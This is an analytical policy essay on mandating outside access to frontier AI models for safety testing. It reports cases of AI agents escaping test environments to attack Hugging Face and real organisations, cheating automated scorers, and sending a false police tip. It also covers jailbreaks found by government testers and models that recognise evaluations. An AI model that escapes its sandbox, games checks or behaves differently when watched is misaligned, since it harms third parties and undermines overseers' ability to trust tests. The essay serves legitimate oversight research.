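Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, Lutnick's order barred foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

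Anthropic had not refused anyone a test before the US government directed it to suspend access. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts that the US government and UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

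The directive applied only to Anthropic. It restricted who could use the company's models and set penalties for serving foreigners without a licence. It did not require Anthropic to give anyone access, so it was not an access mandate.

Lutnick lifted the controls on terms that came closer to a mandate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments. The first commitment on Anthropic's own list is to give government testers expanded early access to models that substantially advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. It is unclear whether the "protocols" in Lutnick's letter include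 that access. If they do, Anthropic, at least, has to provide access to keep its models on sale.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Sexton argues that the government already has a standing veto over which models reach the market. On that view, testing is voluntary in law but not in practice, because no company would risk losing its best product for weeks by refusing testers.

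But a threat can compel testing only if a company that accepts testing is safer than one that refuses, and Anthropic lost its models after accepting. Sexton adds that the officials whom Amazon alerted had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. The episode gave companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which may include offering early access, but they could not learn from it how much access would be enough. An unwritten threat also does not limit how long officials may keep a model or what they may do with it, and a new Commerce Secretary could abandon it without a vote. American testing in 2026 is therefore better described as voluntary under pressure than as compulsory.

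Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to codify a review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic went further in its statement on the directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This power would be a release gate only if developers had to wait for a review before launching, but either way it would reduce their legal freedom. In return, they would know the rules in advance, and their competitors would face the same ones.

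### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that mention outside evaluators and carry fines, but these laws do not require developers to give evaluators access to their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

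A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish required documents, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework, but cannot seek a penalty for turning evaluators away. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

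New York's RAISE Act copies the disclosure rules almost word for word. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office may add reporting and publication duties by regulation. These would more naturally mean further disclosure than access to models.

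Both legislatures considered requiring audits. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on "independent third-party audit requirements" in an earlier draft of California's SB 53. In the enacted law, the section with that number covers updating definitions. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A later New York State Senate bill, which is not law, would have the office write rules for third-party verifiers.

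The two laws can still make a voluntary promise binding. If a large developer's framework says that an outside evaluator will test every new model before release, breaking that promise is a violation. The developer can avoid this by keeping the framework vague, or by changing it and publishing a justification within 30 days. The laws also remove a possible obstacle to early testing, because giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it and so does not trigger the duty to publish a report. A model that stays inside the company does not trigger that duty either, but its developer must send the state confidential summaries of its own assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

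Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, SB 53 risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. An attorney general who reads a company's summary of its own tests has few ways to discover that the tests were poor. California's whistleblower protections help only when an employee knows of a problem and is willing to report it.

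Defenders of disclosure requirements see them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also supports SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The disagreement is partly about timing. A legislature that waits for better evidence before requiring access will rely on evidence that the developers selected.

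### Named evaluators

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines a "third-party evaluator", so a consultancy that spent two days reading a developer's documents could count, as could METR after months of testing. A law can specify who qualifies by designating a particular body, such as CAISI, or by having the government license private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would, or keep an official list. Anthropic has proposed a list in a draft bill that it presented to members of Congress. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

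A developer that can choose any evaluator can avoid one known for harsh reports or replace one that asks for too much, and the public may never learn about the refusal. If the law designates one public body, that body knows when a developer has turned it away and can report the refusal or seek a penalty. It can also run the same tests on every company's models, which makes the results easier to compare. Licensing or listing evaluators keeps out unqualified firms, but these methods do less to stop a developer from seeking a lenient evaluator if it can still choose among those approved.

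Naming an evaluator also has disadvantages. A single agency may be slow, and Sexton warns that if it had authority over releases, a White House could use that authority for reasons unrelated to safety. Private assessors would be further from political control, but Sexton fears that they could approve whatever the companies paying them submit, and they would find it harder to obtain classified information. A developer free to choose its evaluator can hire the best specialist for a particular risk, including a small organisation that has not applied for a licence. A law that names a weak evaluator would be worse than a voluntary arrangement with a strong one, especially if developers treated the legal minimum as all the outside testing they needed.

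## Whether voluntary access is enough

By May 2026 five leading American developers had agreed to let government testers examine their unreleased models, and no law obliged them to do it. Supporters of an access mandate therefore have to show more than that outside testing is useful. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders find serious problems that developers miss or report late.
2. Voluntary access does not reliably let outsiders do this.
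3. A law can secure better access without wrecking cooperation or endangering the models' security.
4. Milder tools, such as disclosure rules, liability, terms in government contracts and legal protection for independent researchers, would not do as well.

Whether a law can secure better access without unacceptable downsides depends on its design. A right to a customer account would affect trust and security very differently from a right to station inspectors in a developer's office, so premise 3 cannot be judged in general. The record since 2024 is relevant to the other three premises.

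### What outsiders have found

By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and could still get past the safeguards of all of them, according to MLex (2025). Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

Developers already knew that their safeguards had weaknesses, so outside testing adds something when it finds one the company had missed. Joint work on biological risks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to that. AISI reports that its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. CAISI found that users could get past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed something or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched these weaknesses,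 according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Private evaluators have examined what models do inside the companies. METR's researcher at Anthropic found a gap in the monitoring of internal agents that the company had overlooked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a larger exercise, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The risk report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions,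 some of them by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The companies supplied much of the information behind METR's report, but no developer could have made the comparison alone, because none can see its competitors' internal models. METR published its warning in May, two months before an experiment went wrong. The warning was too general for anyone to predict from it which experiment that would be.

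### Models outside their test environments

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. METR found that some tasks were accidentally impossible, and that agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared what they learned on a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied their software packages.

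Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It also reported that its security team had noticed the anomalous activity internally, though Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two teams spoke. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and when OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

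OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed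 to reach had not noticed anything. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Researchers with no special access to any model found the next group of cases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from a web security service and a Portuguese web archive, which agents had used to send requests to other sites. It reports failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive probing of other government websites. Transluce, the research lab that published the work, told OpenAI what it had found, though some of the activity is not clearly attributable to OpenAI, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of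 Education, Other Agencies* (2026). OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' behaviour. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that Sam Altman conceded the company had not been "as fast as we would have liked".

Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases on 9 October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company found them in the transcript review it began in July. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives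 the dates of discovery, and Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* gives those for an earlier case in Australia.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed it, and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July; it contacted them on 27 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June | OpenAI, in August; it told the Australian agency on 10 September | CNN, Mint |
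| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | OpenAI, Willison |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September; it told the police in early October | Search Engine Journal, The Business Times |

These cases leave little doubt that developers report late. Twelve weeks passed before the Australian agency heard from OpenAI, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the police tip. The cases are weaker evidence that outsiders need access to models. Hugging Face found the attack because it was the victim, Transluce used public records, and Anthropic found its own incidents once it looked. A compulsory test before release would probably have missed most of these incidents, and would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI did not mean to release.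 To catch them, an outsider would have needed the activity logs and the monitoring system while the tests were running.

Outside testers have also had accidents. Another company, Irregular, built the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A law that gives more testers access to powerful models also creates more places from which the models can get out.

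### What developers already agree to

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

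On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says the two older partnerships had been renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directions. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This matters for weapons risks because the people who can recognise a dangerous answer often work on secret programmes.

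CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST's announcement leaves out how long the evaluations took, what they found and what was fixed as a result, so the total is evidence that companies cooperate but not of how much the testers learned. Meta was not among the five, although SecureWorld concluded that every major US frontier developer was now taking part. Meta joined the White House framework in August.

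The companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. Companies that help the government test models also help to define what a safe model is. Tests done for these reasons can still be useful, but the reasons could change. A company would have less reason to cooperate if it expected a bad result, or if a competitor had stopped cooperating without suffering for it.

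### Where voluntary access has fallen short

Some access has come too late to affect a release. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025, TIME reported that August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments asked companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which left room for both interpretations.

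Testers with access may have little time. Outside teams had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The developer also decides which questions outside investigators may examine. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards had been active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder lists the access investigators would need, including the ability to run the models involved and search the training data.

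METR and Redwood Research got much of what they needed from OpenAI, which invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts when they pointed out gaps. But the agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They explain that it excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, two months before the attack. OpenAI allowed the published report to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred.

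Evaluators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to be careful about what they publish. METR acknowledges that it was "consciously aware" during the investigation that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This drawback of voluntary access would not show up in a count of completed evaluations.

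Voluntary access also lets developers choose whom to serve, though governments can pressure them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had to wait for access, and the United States has asked to get access before Britain. After the summer's incidents, the European Commission decided that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was insufficient and asked them for more, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites Euronews.

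Finally, either side can leave a voluntary arrangement. Sexton objects that developers can walk away from testing at any time, which he thinks the public would never accept in other industries with comparable dangers. None of the five had done so by May 2026, but the government's side has been less steady. SecureWorld notes that CAISI still lacks permanent legal standing and that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as its director before White House officials forced him out over his ties to Anthropic. Estimates of its budget range from about $10 million to Sexton's figure of $15 million, and he wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. A law that required developers to submit models to an agency of that size could delay testing without improving it.

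Voluntary access has produced most of the findings described above, so it works some of the time. But developers control its timing, duration and scope, and they have the most reason to restrict it when the findings might embarrass them. This supports the claim that voluntary access is unreliable, though it does not show that compulsory access would be better.

### The case against compulsion

Opponents of a mandate can argue that if the companies that matter already give testers unreleased models with the safeguards removed, a law would only add paperwork and penalties. It would also lock in a practice that has changed a great deal in two years. Testers gained this access without legal powers, and the agreements that OpenAI signed with METR and Apollo Research in November go further than most legislatures would think to require.

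A more serious worry is that legal requirements would make developers less candid. Testers depend on help that is hard to specify in law, such as a warning about a known weakness, an engineer's guess about where to look, or a second data set when the first is incomplete. A company that might be fined based on its answers would send them through lawyers and have reason to give only what the statute listed. Companies' wariness of the EU's AI Office, which can punish them, supports this worry.

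METR's experience complicates this objection, because the evaluator's candour matters too. Voluntary access may make developers more open with evaluators, but it also gives evaluators a reason to be less open with the public. A mandate might reverse both effects. Some of the loss in developers' openness could be avoided if one body had the right of access but no power to punish, and another handled enforcement only when a developer refused. Nobody has tried this with frontier models for long enough to show whether companies would still volunteer more than the minimum.

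Rules may also slow American and British companies relative to foreign rivals. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every release waited for a full 30-day review, the delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss could be much smaller, because testers can work on checkpoints while the developer finishes the model, and the developer can keep using the model internally. It could also be larger. Sexton, who favours a mandate, concedes that new frontier models appear every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The objection therefore applies mainly to rules that hold back release until a review is finished, and to reviews with no time limit. A duty to give testers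 a copy of the model while other preparations continue would add little delay.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, adds that outside assessment is not always worth its cost. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three uses. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also apply different methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the conclusions hold up. Or they can supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

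The Forum considers these assessments most valuable when a model has reached or is close to a dangerous level of capability, when the developer is using a new kind of safeguard, and when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough. Few organisations can do these assessments well, and repeating tests comprehensively takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and points out that internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do.

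This is sensible advice for allocating scarce testers, and a legislator could adopt much of it by limiting a mandate to the most capable models. But in the Forum's account, the developer usually decides whether a model is close enough to a threshold to need an outside check. If the developer's tests wrongly showed that a model was far from the threshold, there would be no outside check to find the error. The principle of minimum information raises a similar problem, because the developer would judge what information evaluators need. The Forum's scheme also fits the summer's incidents poorly, because the testing itself caused the harm, before any question of release arose.

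### Disclosure, liability and other milder tools

The best evidence for a milder approach comes from disclosure. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents. The October cases came out of the same effort. One company's announcement led another to find problems it had missed for months, without any outsider having to see a model. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly beforehand, which suggests that they missed the problems because they hadn't looked closely enough, not because they lacked access.

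Disclosure still depends on someone noticing the incident, though. OpenAI announced the incident after Hugging Face had caught the intruders, and a less alert victim might have delayed both discovery and disclosure. On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times. The requirement should shorten the time between discovery and notification, but it can shorten delays in discovery, such as the ten weeks in which Anthropic did not know about the police tip, only by encouraging companies to look sooner.

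Liability gives developers a financial reason to look for problems in their models. A company that must pay for the damage its agents cause will spend more on containment, without the law having to specify how. But victims can claim only if they know that they have been harmed and by whom. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and Hugging Face, which had noticed, could not at first identify the model. Compensation also works badly for the harms that worry governments most, because no company could pay for a pandemic. Liability would make voluntary testing more attractive, but it could also make a company reluctant to commission a report that a claimant's lawyers might later obtain.

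A government can require access in its contracts without a new statute, but a company can decline those terms. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, SecureWorld reports, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Anthropic refused its largest potential customer on principle, and another company might do the same over access. Contract terms also cover only developers that sell to the government, and they let officials attach demands unrelated to safety.

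The last alternative is a legal safe harbour, which protects independent researchers from being sued or shut out for testing a model in good faith. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop that Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers helped to organise broadly agreed on the need for one, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, argued there that existing protections for software security testing should expressly extend to tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's interface, since the flaw affects both the developer and any company that builds on the interface.

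A safe harbour is cheap and would help people like Transluce's researchers, whose work shows how much outsiders can learn without a developer's cooperation. It would not give them access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a developer's internal logs. Disclosure, liability and contract terms would not guarantee that access either, although they might encourage a company to grant it. Together, these measures would probably deal with much of the late reporting. They would do less about problems that the developer has not noticed and that leave no trace outside the company.

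A narrower law would require access only after something has gone wrong. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to the investigators' post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The commenter based the idea on the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Such a law would not affect ordinary releases, and it would have let METR ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out in August. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so legislators would also have to decide whether the company may keep using the model in the meantime. The requirement would take effect only when somebody reported the incident, and in several of the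 2026 cases nobody outside the company knew there was anything to report.

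## What an evaluation can establish once access is granted

Evaluators with access to a model can observe how it performs on particular tests. Legislators who require access, whether before release or after an incident, assume that this is enough to find out whether the model is dangerous. But suppose evaluators find that one version of a model, with a certain set of tools, failed 40 hacking tasks. A minister can't conclude from that result alone whether criminals will use the model on sale to break into hospitals. Someone also has to assume that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, that the tasks resemble what criminals do, that the model on sale behaves like the one tested, and that any remaining risk is small enough to accept.

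### From a test result to a claim about risk

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do. A tester with a clumsy prompt or too few attempts may record a failure where a patient attacker would succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the institutes wrote for outside evaluators, warns that without effective elicitation evaluators risk "significantly misestimating what a model can do". Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, because the score then partly reflects the tuning. The network therefore advises them to set aside 20–30% of the questions and not look at them until the tuning is over.

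The effort testers should make depends on the effort attackers would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because it listed techniques such as fine-tuning and tool use but did not show that they matched the efforts of real attackers.

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests checking an elicitation method by trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If the method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure on a new model reduces the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed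 on them. An access law could usefully cover the reference model as well as the new one.

Tests may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The collections imitate attackers, not ordinary customers, so this is only limited evidence that the tests are unrealistic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

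UK AISI found a more worrying mismatch after its own accident in July, when Mythos 5 acted against real people during a hacking test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They asked each model whether continuing would harm real people, and separately let it carry on with the task. Six of the seven models frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. An evaluator who only asked questions would have overestimated how safely these models behave.

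Even a realistic test applies only to the version tested. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A developer could as easily improve a model after the testers had left. Results also depend on how a company runs the model. The International Network warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded copy, for example one with its numbers stored less precisely, and advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores.

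### A 30-day review that finds nothing

Suppose a law gives a public institute access to an unreleased model, and its testers run 10,000 independent trials for one dangerous behaviour, which never appears. They can say with 95% confidence that the model does this fewer than about three times in 10,000 runs. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, they would still have about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of never seeing it.

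What an institute should believe after a test depends on what it believed before. Suppose it thought it equally likely that a model never shows a particular flaw and that it shows the flaw once in 10,000 runs on average. If the institute then finds no instance in 10,000 runs, that result was certain in the first case and had a 37% chance in the second. The probability that the model has the flaw falls from 50% to 0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 27%. A single confirmed instance would have raised it to 100%, because a model without the flaw could not have produced one.

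Positive findings are stronger evidence because one instance proves that the model can do something, while no number of clean runs proves that it cannot. Others can also check a positive finding by repeating the run, and the developer can try to fix the fault. Positive findings can still mislead if the scoring program made a mistake or the testers gave the model help that no attacker would have. Their advantage also disappears for common failures. Kaur gives the example of a 520-prompt test meant to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. In that test, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, because a model that failed 1% of the time would probably have failed several times. A short review can therefore be convincing about frequent problems, but governments worry most about rare ones.

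Careful testers word negative results to claim only what they observed. The AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and reported "no confirmed instances". Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5, often refused the tasks. A refusal gives little evidence of whether a model would have sabotaged the work if it had agreed to do it.

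### Deciding what is safe enough

The institute in the example still has to decide whether a 27% chance of a rare flaw is acceptable. Under the standard decision-theory rule Kaur uses, if releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, release is justified only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. After the clean review, the odds are about 0.37 to 1. A government that considers an unsafe release twice as bad as a needless delay can allow the release. One that considers it a hundred times as bad would need about 46,000 clean trials, more than four times as many as the institute ran. The trials don't determine which value of L a government should use.

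Evaluators have no agreed threshold for how much danger is acceptable. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the leaders of UK AISI warned the prime minister in a 30 November letter that developers set their own, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks.

Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at a doubling of the company's pace of AI research. thezvi quotes an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that Anthropic could not confidently place itself below two. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. For biological and cyber risks, thezvi asks what result would have changed the company's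 mind and finds no clear answer. A law could address part of this problem by requiring developers or regulators to write down, before testing starts, which results would count as too dangerous, though they would still have to choose the number.

### Models that recognise tests

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become hard to defend. UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

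A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested does not necessarily act on it. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to what evaluators need to know. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic had an automated investigator look inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The investigator found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

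Suspecting a test can affect models' behavior in different ways. Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models in UK AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. Mythos 5 had instead decided, on poor grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated, and carried on. Although the researchers had access to GPT-6 Astra, they left it out of several results because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they could not trust their conclusions.

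In the 30-day example, suppose as a worst case that the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only 400 of the 10,000 trials could then reveal the flaw. The chance of missing it would rise from 37% to about 96%, and a clean result would lower the institute's estimate of the probability that the model has the flaw only from 50% to 49%. Matching the original result, which was already weak, would take 250,000 trials. Nobody knows how close real models come to this worst case.

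Capability tests are less affected when a model recognises them, because the model would still have to hold back deliberately to distort the result. Behaviour tests are affected most, because a model that noticed the test and wanted to do well would behave well. Bad behaviour is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say so in real use.

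The possibility that a model recognizes a test strengthens Apollo Research's case for white-box access when testing for deception. The International Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of the test that a model expresses, and warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Evaluators also need evidence from outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one method among several, alongside monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. An outsider who can run only fixed tests misses the records of models doing real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. More time also helps, because realistic tests take longer to build and evaluators may have to replace those that a model recognizes.

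Deeper access may still not settle the question. Anthropic has complete access to its own models and, according to cheema, has not worked out how much recognising a test changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore recommends stronger safeguards after release as well as standard terms of access for outside evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary but argues that it cannot be the "center of gravity" of control. It puts more weight on staged release, live usage data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. If that is right, a mandate that ends at release cuts evaluators off just as the most realistic evidence begins to arrive.

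### When people read a test as approval

One objection to requiring official tests of every frontier model is that customers may treat them as certificates of safety, despite the limits of testing. A hospital might skip its own checks, an insurer might lower its price, and the developer would certainly use the test in its marketing. In the 30-day example, "the government found nothing" would sound much more reassuring than "a 27% chance of a hidden flaw." An official test could do more harm than good if it made people less careful. The danger is greatest with a release gate, because the public can infer from the release alone that the model passed.

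How serious this objection is depends on what people would rely on without official tests. Many would rely on the developer's own tests rather than become more careful, and those tests have the same statistical limits and come from a company with a commercial interest in the results. The objection is therefore a better reason to control how officials present their results than to avoid testing.

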